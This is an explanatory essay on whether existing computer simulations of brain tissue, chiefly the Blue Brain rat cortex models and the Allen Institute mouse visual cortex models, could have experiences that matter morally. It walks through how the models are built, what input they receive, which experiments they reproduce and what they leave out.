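# Could existing simulations of cortex, retina and hippocampus have experiences that matter morally?

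## What a simulation of brain tissue computes, and what it would take for it to have welfare

Neuroscientists study the brain partly through component simulations, which are computer models of one part of a brain, run without a model of the rest. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, built by the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne. It models 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The Allen Institute in Seattle has a model of mouse primary visual cortex with roughly 230,000 neurons, and other groups have modelled the retina and CA1, a part of the hippocampus involved in memory and navigation.

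People build these models to explain what electrodes record from real tissue. The models also raise a moral question, because in a living animal that tissue takes part in feeling a touch or seeing a shape. If a good enough model of the tissue had experiences, and some were unpleasant, running the model could harm it. How seriously to take this possibility depends largely on what the computer calculates.

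### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, around −70 millivolts (mV) at rest. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and its axon carries signals away. When the voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, notes that a given neuron's spikes all have roughly the same shape, so the shape can't carry information. Many models therefore record only when each spike happens.

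A synapse is the junction between the axon of one neuron and (usually) a dendrite of another. When a spike arrives, the axon releases a chemical that briefly opens channels in the receiving cell. Excitation pushes that cell's voltage up towards the firing threshold, and inhibition holds it down. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline, change how whole populations of neurons respond.

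### One step of the calculation

Most models of this kind rest on some version of one equation for the membrane voltage V:

C dV/dt = −g_L (V − E_L) − g_syn (V − E_syn) + I

C is the capacitance of the membrane, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The g_L term is a leak that pulls the voltage back to its resting value, E_L. The g_syn term is the effect of open synapses, which pull the voltage towards E_syn. I is any current from outside, for instance from an experimenter's electrode.

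For example, a simulated neuron might have a capacitance C of 100 picofarads, a leak conductance g_L of 5 nanosiemens and a resting voltage E_L of −70 mV. It starts at rest and receives a steady current of 50 picoamperes, with no synaptic input. The leak term is zero at rest, so the voltage initially rises at 50/100 = 0.5 mV per millisecond. If the computer advances the simulation in steps of 0.025 milliseconds, the first step raises the voltage by 0.0125 mV, to −69.9875 mV. The leak is now slightly above zero, so the next rise is slightly smaller, and the rises keep shrinking as the leak grows. The voltage settles where the leak cancels the injected current, which is 50/5 = 10 mV above rest, at −60 mV. The time constant, C/g_L, is 20 milliseconds, or 800 steps. After that time, the voltage has covered about 63 percent of the distance and is near −63.7 mV.

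The other term represents synapses. If an excitatory synapse with E_syn = 0 mV opens a conductance of 1 nS while the cell is at rest, it lets in 70 pA, more than the electrode supplied. A conductance of 1 nS is realistic, since Markram and colleagues put the average for a single packet of transmitter at an excitatory synapse at 0.85 nS. The same calculation applies to inhibition, with a lower E_syn. If an inhibitory conductance of 2 nS with E_syn = −80 mV stays open while the electrode supplies its 50 pA, the cell settles near −65.7 mV instead of −60 mV.

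The model described so far doesn't produce spikes. The simplest way to add them is with a rule. When V reaches a threshold, the simulation records the time, sends a spike and resets V to a lower value. With a threshold of −50 mV, the neuron above never fires at 50 pA and fires repeatedly at any current above 100 pA. More detailed models replace the rule with equations for the ion channels that produce real spikes, and use them to calculate each spike's rise and fall.

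The update I have just been avoiding calling a method is Euler's, and it uses the slope at the start of each step.

The Blue Brain models and the detailed version of the Allen model run on a program called NEURON. By default, NEURON uses an "implicit" variant of Euler's method, which keeps the calculation stable by using the slope at the end of each time step.

### Three ways to model a neuron

A multicompartment neuron consists of many short segments, each with its own voltage and copy of the membrane equation. An extra term in the equation couples each segment to its neighbour by adding a current equal to the coupling conductance times the difference between the neighbour's voltage and its own. If the neighbour's voltage is 5 mV higher and the coupling conductance is 10 nS, 50 pA flows in, the same as from the electrode in the earlier example. A signal that arrives far out on a dendrite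 therefore reaches the cell body late and weakened.

Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *CoreNEURON*, list what the computer does at each time step. It delivers the spikes due at each synapse, adds up the channel and synaptic currents, and solves for all the coupled voltages together. Then it updates the state of every channel and synapse and checks which neurons have crossed threshold. They count about 20,000 equations per neuron in the 2015 Blue Brain model, or over 600 million for the whole circuit. That model leaves out most of the axon. A spike arrives at the receiving synapse after a delay, which Markram and colleagues calculated from the axon's length and a conduction speed of 0.3 metres per second.

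A point neuron has a single voltage and no shape. The Allen Institute's software can run the same network with point neurons or with neurons that have dendrites. In *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, Dai, Gratiy and colleagues (2020) explain that switching to point neurons preserves which cells connect to which but ignores where on the dendrites the synapses sit. That loss is small for some purposes but may matter for others. In *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics*, Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2025) gave a model neuron two segments, one for the cell body and one for the far end of the main dendrite, which let it fire a rapid burst when signals reached both at about the same time. Some researchers think such bursts have a role in conscious perception, but a standard point neuron has no separate places for the two signals to arrive.

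Multicompartment models vary in how much biophysical detail they include, though. The Allen model in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* has 51,978 multicompartment neurons surrounded by 178,946 point neurons. The multicompartment neurons have passive dendrites, which conduct current but have no active channels.

Models fitted only to input and output are further from the biology. A filter model, for example, takes in a film and predicts the spikes that cells in the visual thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, would send in response. Its predictions can be accurate even if nothing in the model corresponds to the cells and synapses between input and output.

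A model can match recordings of brain activity with less detail than one might expect. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a 45,000-neuron model of one layer of mouse visual cortex that still did satisfactorily on many measurements after "extreme simplification", although the numerical agreement got worse. A good match to recorded activity is therefore weak evidence that a model has the inner workings of the tissue. If experience depends on those inner workings, the match is also weak evidence that the model has experiences.

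### Why every component simulation needs substitute input

If the synaptic term and the injected current are both zero, the neuron in the example stays at −70 mV. A network of such neurons stays silent, because no cell receives a spike from another. In an animal, signals from the senses and the rest of the brain keep a patch of cortex active. A component simulation lacks those signals, so its builders have to replace them with artificial spikes, currents or noise.

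Modellers drive simulated neurons in several ways. Markram and colleagues injected a steady current into each cell body, let synapses release transmitter at random, and in some experiments sent spikes down simulated fibres from the thalamus. *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model* covers a common choice for point neurons, a Poisson process, in which spikes arrive at random times but at a constant average rate. In *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model*, Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues (2018) drove the Allen model with spike trains from filter models.

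How a simulation represents the tissue's surroundings can greatly change the activity it produces. The Blue Brain experiments represented them with two settings: the strength of the injected current, and the level of calcium in the fluid around the cells, which affects how readily synapses release transmitter. With the current at about 90 percent of what a neuron needs to fire, and calcium at 2.0 millimolar, as in a typical slice of tissue in a dish, the model produced synchronised bursts about once a second. With the same current and calcium at 1.0 millimolar, close to reported values for the living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. Recordings from real slices showed the same change, so it is not an artefact of the software.

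The settings also changed how the model responded to a stimulus. Under settings meant to resemble tissue in a dish, a single spike in as few as four thalamic fibres set off an all-or-nothing wave of activity across the whole model. Under settings meant to resemble a living animal, the response stayed local and grew with the stimulus.

Pastorelli and colleagues call irregular firing of this general kind "wakefulness-like" and slow synchronous activity "deep-sleep-like". Readers could easily infer too much from those names, since the Blue Brain model had the same wiring in both conditions and the experimenters switched it between them by changing a number. Activity is "in vivo-like" if it resembles recordings from a living animal on stated measures such as firing rates, and it can meet that standard even when the input behind it is noise that carries no information about any world.

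Substitute input also usually runs in one direction. The modelled piece still receives its own activity through recurrent connections, but it gets no feedback from later stages of processing unless someone adds a substitute. A substitute prepared in advance cannot respond to what the model does.

### Experience, valence and moral patients

A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to taste salt or have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat, even though it responds to heat. A threshold for experience would be the set of conditions, if any, that a system must meet to have experience at all.

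Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. Pain has negative valence, but some experiences, such as seeing a grey wall, may have none. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, and its welfare is how well or badly things go for it. On the most common view, valenced experience is enough to make something a moral patient, because its life can then go better or worse from its own point of view.

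Some philosophers base moral status on interests or goals rather than experience, and some environmental ethicists extend it to species and ecosystems. These views seem unlikely to give moral status to a simulated patch of cortex, which has no body to maintain and pursues no goals, so the case for concern depends on whether it has experiences.

### What has to be true for a model to matter

That case usually runs by likeness. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals, and the same thought extends to virtual parts of animals: if the living thing can suffer, perhaps a close enough model can too. For a component simulation, the argument needs a "yes" to each of these:

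1. Would the living part, cut off from its brain, have experience?
2. Does the model reproduce what matters about that part?
3. Can a digital model have experience at all?

People tend to skip the question of whether a piece of living brain tissue would feel anything alone. A whole rat feels things, but this does not show that a third of a cubic millimetre of its cortex would. The fair comparison for the model is a piece of tissue kept alive and given the same artificial signals.

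Theories of consciousness disagree about what a model of brain tissue must reproduce to have experiences. Point neurons might be enough if only the pattern of spikes matters, but if events inside dendrites are essential, point neurons and many multicompartment neurons would be inadequate. Functionalists hold that the right organisation is enough for experience whatever the material, including in a digital model, and their critics deny this.

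The argument that a simulation has experience because it resembles brain tissue fails if any of its steps fails. If isolated cortex feels nothing, a perfect model of it has no experience to reproduce. If the model omits what matters for experience, or if no digital model can feel, then any experience the tissue would have had does not carry over to the model. Someone could still claim that the model has experience for an unrelated reason, such as that all information processing involves a little of it. But that claim would also apply to ordinary software, and it would not depend on the model's resemblance to a brain.

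Most people who look into these three questions will end up unsure about at least one, and the chances of each "yes" have to be multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each "yes" a one-in-two chance, assuming the earlier answers are also "yes". The chance that the model has any experience by this route is then one in eight. With one in ten at each stage, it is one in a thousand. Each chance has to take the earlier answers into account because the questions are connected. For example, a theory on which local recurrent activity suffices for experience makes experience more likely both in isolated tissue and in a model that reproduces that activity.

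Even if a simulation has experiences, they may lack valence, meaning that none of them feel good or bad. A piece of visual cortex might conceivably experience light and dark without any pleasure or displeasure, and it is unclear whether anything could then go well or badly for it. If we give even odds that a simulation with experiences has some with valence, the one-in-eight chance of experience becomes a one-in-sixteen chance of experience that is good or bad for the simulation.

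## The Blue Brain models of rat somatosensory cortex

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in 2005 at the Swiss university EPFL, produced two models of rat somatosensory cortex. The 2015 model covers a column of tissue less than half a millimetre wide. Its successor appeared in final form in January 2026 and covers all of the primary somatosensory cortex except the part that serves the whiskers. In both, the builders tried to include every neuron in the chosen volume, whatever its function. If likeness to living tissue can give a model experiences, these two are among the best candidates, so it matters how the builders achieved that likeness and how the models still differ from living tissue.

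### Building the 2015 model

Markram and colleagues began with slices of living brain from two-week-old rats. They recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify by shape, which they did into 55 types, and the team traced 1,009 of these neurons in three dimensions. Basket cells, for example, make up about half of the inhibitory neurons and send their axons to the bodies of other cells.

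Cutting a slice of brain tissue cuts branches off the neurons in it. A program regrew the severed branches, then made copies of each neuron with small random changes to the angles and lengths of its branches. Without these varied copies, the model would have consisted of about a thousand shapes, each repeated thirty times.

The team counted neurons in stained cortical tissue and found about 108,700 per cubic millimetre. Published figures ran from 40,000 to 80,000, too few to account for the number of synapses. To set the width of the model, they widened a cylinder of neurons until the density of dendrites at its centre had almost stopped rising, at a radius of 210 micrometres. The model spans the full depth of the cortex, about 2.1 millimetres, so it has a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres and contains roughly 31,000 neurons, 87 percent of them excitatory. For each position, a program picked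 a cell shape whose branches would reach the layers where that type of cell normally has branches.

Nobody had a map of which neurons in this tissue connect to which, so the team inferred the connections from geometry. Wherever an axon in the model passes close enough to another cell's dendrite, the two could form a synapse. The packed cells had about 638 million such contacts, far more than real tissue has synapses. The team pruned them in three rounds:

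1. They removed some contacts at random.
2. They deleted connections that rested on very few contacts, since real neurons that connect usually do so through several synapses.
3. They removed more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons and the share of connected pairs matched measurements.

About one in seventeen contacts remained, giving about 37 million synapses in 8 million connections. Each neuron sent signals to about 255 others.

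The resulting wiring is typical of this kind of tissue, but no actual rat has it. The team built 42 versions of the circuit, each with different connections, some from measurements of individual animals and some from averages. None of them contains what a particular rat had learned, to the extent that its cortex stored this in which cells connect to which.

To give the model neurons electrical behaviour, the team injected current pulses into more than 3,900 real neurons and found 11 firing patterns, such as steady firing and stuttering. Combining these patterns with the 55 shapes gave 207 "morpho-electrical" types. For each type, a program spread 13 classes of ion channel along the branches and searched for the densities that best reproduced features of the recordings, such as the height and width of the spikes. The team then tested the fitted neurons on stimuli not used in the fitting and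 accepted about 40 percent of the neurons.

Data were scarcest for the synapses. The model has 1,941 kinds of connection between shape types, and the team had measured responses for about twenty of them. For the rest they used averages over broad classes, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells. They tested this method on ten kinds of connection left out of the averaging, and the correlation between simulated and real responses was 0.6. That's decent for a first draft, but most of the synaptic strengths in the model are still educated guesses.

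The model's neurons supply only a fifth of the synapses that a real piece of cortex this size would have. Markram and colleagues estimated that the real tissue contains about 184 million synapses, 147 million of which belong to axons from outside it. For experiments with a stimulus, they added about 2 million synapses from the thalamus, which relays signals from the skin. The steady current described in the first section replaces nearly all the other outside input.

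### What moves the network between synchronous and asynchronous activity

Lowering the calcium around the model's neurons turns slow, synchronised bursts into irregular firing. The bursts start in layer 5, one of the six layers of the cortex, then spread down to layer 6 and up towards the surface. The change to irregular firing is abrupt. It happens at a calcium concentration between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar, depending on which animal's measurements the team used. Near that point, a drop of 0.15 millimolar makes the neurons fire much more independently.

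This is probably because calcium affects excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. When Markram and colleagues lowered calcium from 2.0 to 1.3 millimolar, the balance shifted towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. Above the critical calcium level, inhibition is too weak to stop a burst of excitation from spreading.

Other changes to this balance also affected the network's synchrony. Silencing the upper layers pushed the network towards synchrony, and silencing the deeper layers pushed it away. Blocking the basket cells made it more synchronous than blocking other inhibitory cells did, while blocking the pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, made it less synchronous. The switch took more calcium in smaller pieces of the model, and the critical level fell as size increased, levelling off at about the size of the full column.

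In living cortex, calcium rises to 1.2 or 1.3 millimolar in the transition from waking to sleep, which is about where the model switches. But the model's switch isn't the same as falling asleep or waking up, because an animal's waking state also depends on neuromodulators from the brainstem and other deep structures, which this model lacks, and on much tissue outside the somatosensory cortex.

The team then tried to reproduce several recordings from living animals without adjusting the model to fit them. They kept the network close to the switch. In one test they imitated the flick of a whisker with a single pulse in 60 thalamic fibres. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells responded first, as in real rats. Fewer neurons went quiet after the flick in the model than in the animals.

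### The 2026 model

The successor is about 140 times larger. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) describe placing 4.2 million neurons in a digital atlas of the rat brain, following the curve of the cortex. The model has eight subregions, including those for the jaw, forelimb, hindlimb, trunk and shoulder. It draws on 1,017 traced neurons, sorted into 60 shape types. Geometry and pruning again determined the 9.1 billion local synapses. Another 4.1 billion connect neurons over longer distances, within and between subregions, bringing the total to 13.2 billion. The model also receives fibres from two parts of the thalamus.

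The model lacks the axons that would come in from other parts of the brain, so axons fill only 2 to 11 percent of its space, compared with 17 to 24 percent in real cortex. Dendrites fill 23 to 47 percent, close to the 26 to 46 percent in real tissue.

The model also combines data from different kinds of animal. Where the team lacked data on young rats, it used data from mice, adult rats, or the whisker region. Reimann and colleagues compared the model's wiring with an electron-microscope map of mouse cortex and found that geometry predicts some connections well but fails for two groups of inhibitory neurons, which connect to their targets more selectively. They therefore supply a second version of the wiring that follows the mouse map.

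Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, gave the neurons and synapses their electrical behaviour and ran the simulations. Once they had fitted a part of the model to measurements of that part, they did not change it, so they could not later strengthen a synapse to make a quiet network more active. This makes a match between the network and a living brain more impressive, because fewer adjustments could have produced it.

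### Noise in place of the rest of the brain

The first simulations produced no activity. Isbister and colleagues roughly estimate that the full model lacks about two synapses from outside neurons for every synapse it contains, and that the seven-column piece they used for most of their experiments lacks about seven for every one.

In place of the missing input, the team used an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard way to generate a signal that wanders at random but keeps drifting back to an average:

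dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D χ(t)

Here g is the conductance of the artificial input, which works like the synaptic conductance in the first section, and g₀ is its average. The time constant τ determines how fast g drifts back to g₀, χ is random noise, and D sets its strength. The simulation applies this input at the cell body and scales the average and the size of the fluctuations to each neuron, because a large neuron needs more input than a small one to change its voltage by the same amount.

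The neuron from the first section can illustrate the effect. It has a leak conductance of 5 nanosiemens (nS), rests at −70 mV and fires at −50 mV. Suppose that its artificial input averages 1 nS, with a standard deviation of 0.4 nS, and pulls the voltage towards 0 mV. At the average input, the voltage settles near −58 mV, which is too low to fire. Without other input, the voltage reaches −50 mV only if the artificial input doubles to 2 nS, which is 2.5 standard deviations above its average, and stays there for long enough. The neuron therefore fires occasionally, when the noise is high enough, or sooner if spikes from other neurons in the model also raise its voltage.

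Each neuron gets independent noise, so the input has no pattern across cells. The input is all excitatory because the team judged that the model's own inhibitory neurons supply enough inhibition.

The network's activity then depends on ten free parameters. Nine set the strength of the outside drive to nine groups of neurons: the excitatory and inhibitory cells of layers 2/3 (which the team treats as one layer), 4, 5 and 6, and the inhibitory cells of layer 1. The tenth sets the size of the drive's fluctuations relative to its average. To find the values, the team first disconnected the neurons from each other and measured how much drive each group needed to fire at a given rate. Then they reconnected the network, measured how far the firing rates were from their targets, corrected the drive and repeated. Five rounds were enough the first time.

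Two results suggest that the noise is a reasonable stand-in for the average amount of missing input. The groups of neurons that needed the strongest drive were the ones missing the most synapses, although the fitting procedure didn't use the synapse counts. Comparing the connected and disconnected networks also showed that the model's own connections raised activity most in the deep layers, while the upper layers depended more on the noise.

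The team also had to decide how active the network should be. Electrodes in a living brain tend to pick up the busiest neurons and miss quiet ones, so recorded firing rates are too high by an unknown amount. Isbister and colleagues therefore tried targets from 10 to 100 percent of the recorded rates. They also varied the calcium level and the noisiness of the input, because the true values in a living brain are uncertain.

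### Which experiments the model reproduced

Isbister and colleagues recreated five laboratory experiments in the model and used two of them to choose its settings. In one, researchers had recorded from the cortex of anaesthetised rats during the flick of a whisker. In the other, they had recorded from awake mice that touched an object with a whisker. Isbister's team activated 5, 10 or 15 percent of the thalamic fibres into the model's central column, with spike times drawn from real recordings. For the whisker flick, 21 of 72 combinations of settings produced responses with timing across the layers similar to that in the rats. The model best matched the anaesthetised recordings when firing rates were lower and there was less noise, and the awake recordings when firing rates were higher and there was more noise.

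For the other three experiments they kept a single group of settings:

- In the first, researchers had used light to silence excitatory cells in layer 4 of living mice during whisker stimulation, and responses in layer 2/3 shrank. The same happened in the model. The team could then do what nobody can do in an animal, which was to cut only the connections from layer 4 to layer 2/3 and leave the layer 4 cells active. The effect was almost the same, so the direct connections probably explain it.
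- The second came from visual cortex. Researchers had activated a group of inhibitory neurons and watched how other cells' responses to visual contrast changed. The model reproduced most of the changes. It had no neurons of another inhibitory type, marked by the protein somatostatin, that responded reliably to contrast, though the original experiment had found some.
- The third had asked how well inhibitory neurons pick up a signal from excitatory ones. In a slice, stimulating ten cells was enough. Under conditions closer to a living brain, the model needed far more, and the signal was clear when the team stimulated a thousand. This is a prediction more than a reproduction, since nobody had run the experiment in a living animal.

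This is good evidence that the model captures how signals move through a patch of cortex in the first fraction of a second after a stimulus. It is weaker evidence about perception, because none of these simulations includes an animal's ongoing behaviour or uses the signal for anything once it has arrived.

### Where the activity departs from a living animal's

Some discrepancies are small. Layer 4 responds too late, and the inhibitory cell types respond in slightly the wrong order. Isbister and colleagues suspect that real thalamic fibres connect preferentially to some inhibitory cells, a preference the model lacks.

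A larger problem appears when the whole model runs. It stayed stable with a target of up to 25 percent of recorded firing rates, but at 30 percent, close to the best estimate for living cortex, bursts spread through all of it. Isbister and colleagues read this as a prediction that real cortex of this kind can't sustain higher rates without bursting. A simpler possibility is that the model is getting too much input. The team had tuned the artificial input on the seven-column piece, and the whole model receives that same input plus the effect of 45 percent more internal synapses, which is mostly excitatory.

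Even in the stable runs, some patches fired above the target rate and nearly in unison, in short packets of activity in layer 6. Rats also show short bouts of shared activity, but in both layers 5 and 6. When the team stimulated the model's forelimb area, the signal spread to a second area and activated only layer 6 there. The team knew of no recordings that confirm this.

eLife, the journal that published both papers, prints the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies beside each article. One reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* objected that more realistic firing rates seemed to bring on highly synchronised activity. The authors called this "bursting", but the reviewer thought that "epileptic-like activity" would fit as well. In reply, the authors added a definition of bursting as "highly synchronous all or nothing events" and agreed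 that it may be characteristic of epilepsy, though they said it was not the focus of the study. They also answered the point about realism. Since electrodes overstate firing rates, they argued, the lower rates at which the network behaves well are probably the true ones.

Comparison with human seizures gives little reason to think that the "epileptic" bursts are the part of the simulation most likely to involve suffering. A seizure that spreads through the whole brain usually makes a person unconscious while it lasts. A seizure confined to the somatosensory cortex can cause tingling or numbness, but the person who feels it also has the rest of a working brain, which the simulation lacks.

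The same reviewer complained that the simulations don't correspond to an animal performing a task or perceiving a relevant touch. The authors agreed that this would be interesting to study but left it to later work. Another reviewer pointed out that real input to the cortex is correlated across neurons, unlike the independent noise in the model. The authors accepted this and predicted that correlated input would make the network's spontaneous activity more correlated.

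### What the models leave out

Isbister and colleagues list two things missing from their model: glia, the non-neuronal cells that support neurons and regulate their surroundings, and gap junctions, which let current flow directly from one neuron to another. They also give all pyramidal cells a single electrical type, although genetic studies of mouse cortex distinguish about ten kinds of excitatory cell in layer 5 alone. The 2015 model has the same limitations.

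Neither model, as published, includes neuromodulators or long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. In both models, if a neuron fires repeatedly, its effect on the next cell may weaken or grow for a second or so, but the synapse then returns to normal, so the network can't learn from a simulated touch.

The models represent the thalamus only as fibres entering the cortex. In an animal, cells in layer 6 send signals back to the thalamus, which can change what it sends next. In the simulations, the experimenters choose when the fibres fire, and the cortex has no effect on their timing. The models also lack the motor cortex, brainstem, spinal cord and body, so their activity doesn't control movements or register the results.

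The project worked on some of these gaps separately. In 2018, members of the team added the effects of acetylcholine to the 2015 circuit, and higher doses moved it from synchronous to asynchronous activity. In 2023 the project published a detailed model of a piece of thalamus. Isbister and colleagues also cite a study of plasticity that uses the 2026 model. Blue Brain does not seem to have published a simulation that combines all three. That matters for any theory on which experience depends on an interaction, such as a loop between cortex and thalamus, because separate simulations of the two don't contain that loop.

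### What the project has claimed about consciousness

Markram's public statements were bolder than the project's papers. In a 2009 TED talk, he said that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years, and promised to send a hologram of it to talk to the audience if the project succeeded. On its website, the project was more cautious about whether consciousness might emerge in a simulation. It said this might happen if consciousness comes from a critical mass of interactions, but that nobody understood consciousness well enough to know.

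Ten years passed without a simulated human brain. In any case, these remarks were about future models of whole brains, and they give no reason to think that a simulated column of rat cortex feels anything. The papers make more modest claims. Markram and colleagues concluded that a network the size of their column is the smallest unit that cortical information processing needs. They based this on how the network's activity changed with its size, and it is a claim about function, not about the minimum size for experience. Isbister and colleagues describe their model as a stepping stone to "more complex questions", including perception.

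The Blue Brain Project ended in 2024, and the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that grew out of it, now looks after the models and software. The full 2026 model and the seven-column piece are free to download. Anyone with enough computing power can run them with whatever settings they like, so if the simulations did matter morally, no single laboratory could decide how people treat them.

### What happens when a person or animal loses somatosensory cortex

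A stroke that destroys the primary somatosensory cortex on one side of the brain impairs touch on the opposite side of the body. The person may be unable to say exactly where something touched them, tell two nearby points from one, know the position of a hand without looking at it, or recognise a key by feel. They can often still notice that something has touched them and whether it is warm, and they usually still feel at least some pain. They remain conscious, can see, hear and think, and can describe what they have lost.

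Mice can detect objects with their whiskers even after losing the equivalent region. In a 2018 experiment at Columbia University, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues trained mice on this task and then destroyed the whisker part of their primary somatosensory cortex. The mice did badly at first but had fully recovered by the next session. Mice that lost the region before training learned the task normally. Other parts of the brain can evidently support this kind of detection, though the experiment doesn't show whether the mice still felt the touch in the same way.

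The 2015 model represents far less tissue than any of these lesions removes. It has 31,000 neurons, less than one percent of the number in the 2026 model, which itself leaves out the whisker region. A rat that lost a piece of cortex the size of the 2015 model would probably behave much as before.

Consciousness as a whole does not depend on the somatosensory cortex, although some of its contents do. When surgeons stimulate this region in awake patients, the patients commonly report tingling in a particular part of the body, which shows that activity there can produce a sensation when the rest of the brain is working. Lesions show what the rest of the brain can do without this region. Neither kind of evidence tells us whether the region could produce a sensation alone, as it would have to in a simulation that leaves out the rest of the brain.

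## The Allen Institute models of mouse visual cortex and the 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex

The Allen Institute's best-known models cover primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Vision is convenient to test because experimenters can show a mouse and a model the same film and compare their spikes. Researchers have long disputed whether activity in V1 is part of an animal's visual experience or only a processing step that leads to it.

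The Allen modellers went back and changed the strengths of synapses until the whole network behaved like recorded cortex, whereas Isbister and colleagues on the Blue Brain team fitted each part of their model to measurements of that part and then left it alone. Each match with a recording is therefore somewhat less surprising in the Allen models.

### From one layer to six

*Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* described the first large model, which covered layer 4, where many fibres from the thalamus end. About 10,000 of its 45,000 neurons had dendrites, and simpler integrate-and-fire neurons surrounded them. The model reproduced various observations, including the results of experiments in which researchers used light to change the activity of particular neurons.

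This agreement depended heavily on which neurons connected to which. Many V1 neurons respond best to edges at one angle, such as vertical or 45 degrees. In the model, excitatory neurons that responded best to similar angles were more likely to connect, and the synapses between them were stronger. Neuroscientists call this pattern "like-to-like" wiring.

A much larger map of real tissue has since supported the rule. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in an awake mouse while it watched films. They then cut roughly a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and traced its wiring with electron microscopes. Studies based on these data found like-to-like connections across the layers of the cortex and between visual areas.

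The next model included all six layers. Billeh, Cai and colleagues described it in 2020 in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data*. It has 230,924 neurons in a cylinder with a radius of 845 micrometres, covering about 2.2 square millimetres of cortical surface. The Allen Institute's *About the model* page lists 17 cell classes, represented by more than 100 neuron models.

The team built two versions of the network. In one, the neurons within 400 micrometres of the centre are multicompartment neurons, surrounded by a ring of point neurons. Without the ring, the outermost multicompartment neurons would have neighbours on only one side and behave oddly. The other version uses only point neurons. Each neuron has a counterpart in the other version, at the same position and with the same connections, so any difference in behaviour must come from the neuron models or the strengths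 of the synapses.

### From the screen to a spike in V1

When a mouse sees a bright vertical bar on a grey screen, its retina processes the image and sends spikes to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to V1. The model replaces both structures with about 17,400 filters, which calculate from a film of the bar how fast the LGN cells they represent would fire.

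Each filter covers a small patch of the screen and combines the brightness of its pixels over the last fraction of a second. In simplified form, its firing rate r is:

r(t) = max(0, r₀ + Σ K(x, y, τ) s(x, y, t − τ))

Here, s is how much brighter or darker than grey the pixel at position (x, y) was τ milliseconds ago. K is the weight the filter gives to that pixel at that delay, r₀ is the rate on a plain grey screen, and the sum runs over all pixels and delays. The "max" stops the rate from falling below zero.

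For example, an "ON" filter, which responds to light, might have a resting rate of 5 spikes per second. If the bar adds 35, the rate rises to 40. A random process then turns this rate into spikes, with about a 4 percent chance of one in each millisecond, or two spikes on average over 50 milliseconds. An "OFF" filter in the same place responds to darkness. If the bar subtracts 20 from its resting rate of 5, the result is −15, which is set to zero, so the filter produces no spikes.

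A V1 neuron in the model receives spikes from a group of these filters, whose arrangement makes it respond more strongly to certain edges. Some neurons also respond more strongly to movement in one direction. The model produces this effect by combining slow filters from one patch of the screen with fast filters from the patch beside it, a mechanism that Anthony Lien and Massimo Scanziani found in mice in 2018.

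For example, suppose the slow filters respond 80 milliseconds after the bar reaches them, the fast ones respond after 40, and the bar takes 40 milliseconds to move from one patch to the other. If the bar crosses the slow patch first, both sets of spikes arrive at 80 milliseconds and together can bring the neuron over its threshold. If it crosses the fast patch first, the spikes arrive at 40 and 120 milliseconds. In a neuron with the 20-millisecond time constant from the first section, only about 2 percent of the first set's effect remains when the second set arrives.

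Once some V1 neurons fire, their spikes reach thousands of others through recurrent connections. Excitatory neurons with similar preferences reinforce each other, and inhibitory neurons keep the activity from spreading out of control. Both kinds also receive random spikes that stand in for input from the rest of the brain. V1 cannot affect the film or the filters in return.

### Tuning the synapses

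Billeh and colleagues took initial synapse strengths from published measurements where they could. They then scaled the strengths for different pairs of cell classes until the network responded to a grey screen and to drifting stripes with firing rates close to those in living mice, without runaway activity. They compared the result with recordings from awake mice made with Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon shafts that record from hundreds of places at once.

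The comparison covered the neurons' firing rates and selectivity. A standard measure of direction selectivity is the difference between a neuron's responses to its preferred direction and to the opposite one, divided by the sum of the two responses. A neuron that fires 10 times a second for stripes moving right and 4 times a second for stripes moving left scores 6/14, or 0.43. Scores range from zero, when the neuron responds equally to both directions, to one, when it does not respond to the opposite direction.

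After tuning, the model roughly matched the recorded distributions of these measures for most cell classes. The tuning had used firing rates directly, so a match in firing rates mainly shows that the network was flexible enough to produce them. The selectivity results are more informative, but they are not a fully independent test because the team also revised its wiring rules when the model's selectivity was wrong.

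The model can also be useful beyond the data it was built to match. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* (2024) used the point-neuron version to study how V1 responds when a moving scene suddenly changes. Some neurons in the upper layers become more excited and others less. One explanation is that V1 compares input from the eyes with a prediction from elsewhere in the brain. The model produced both kinds of response without any such prediction, through competition between visual input and inhibition from other V1 neurons.

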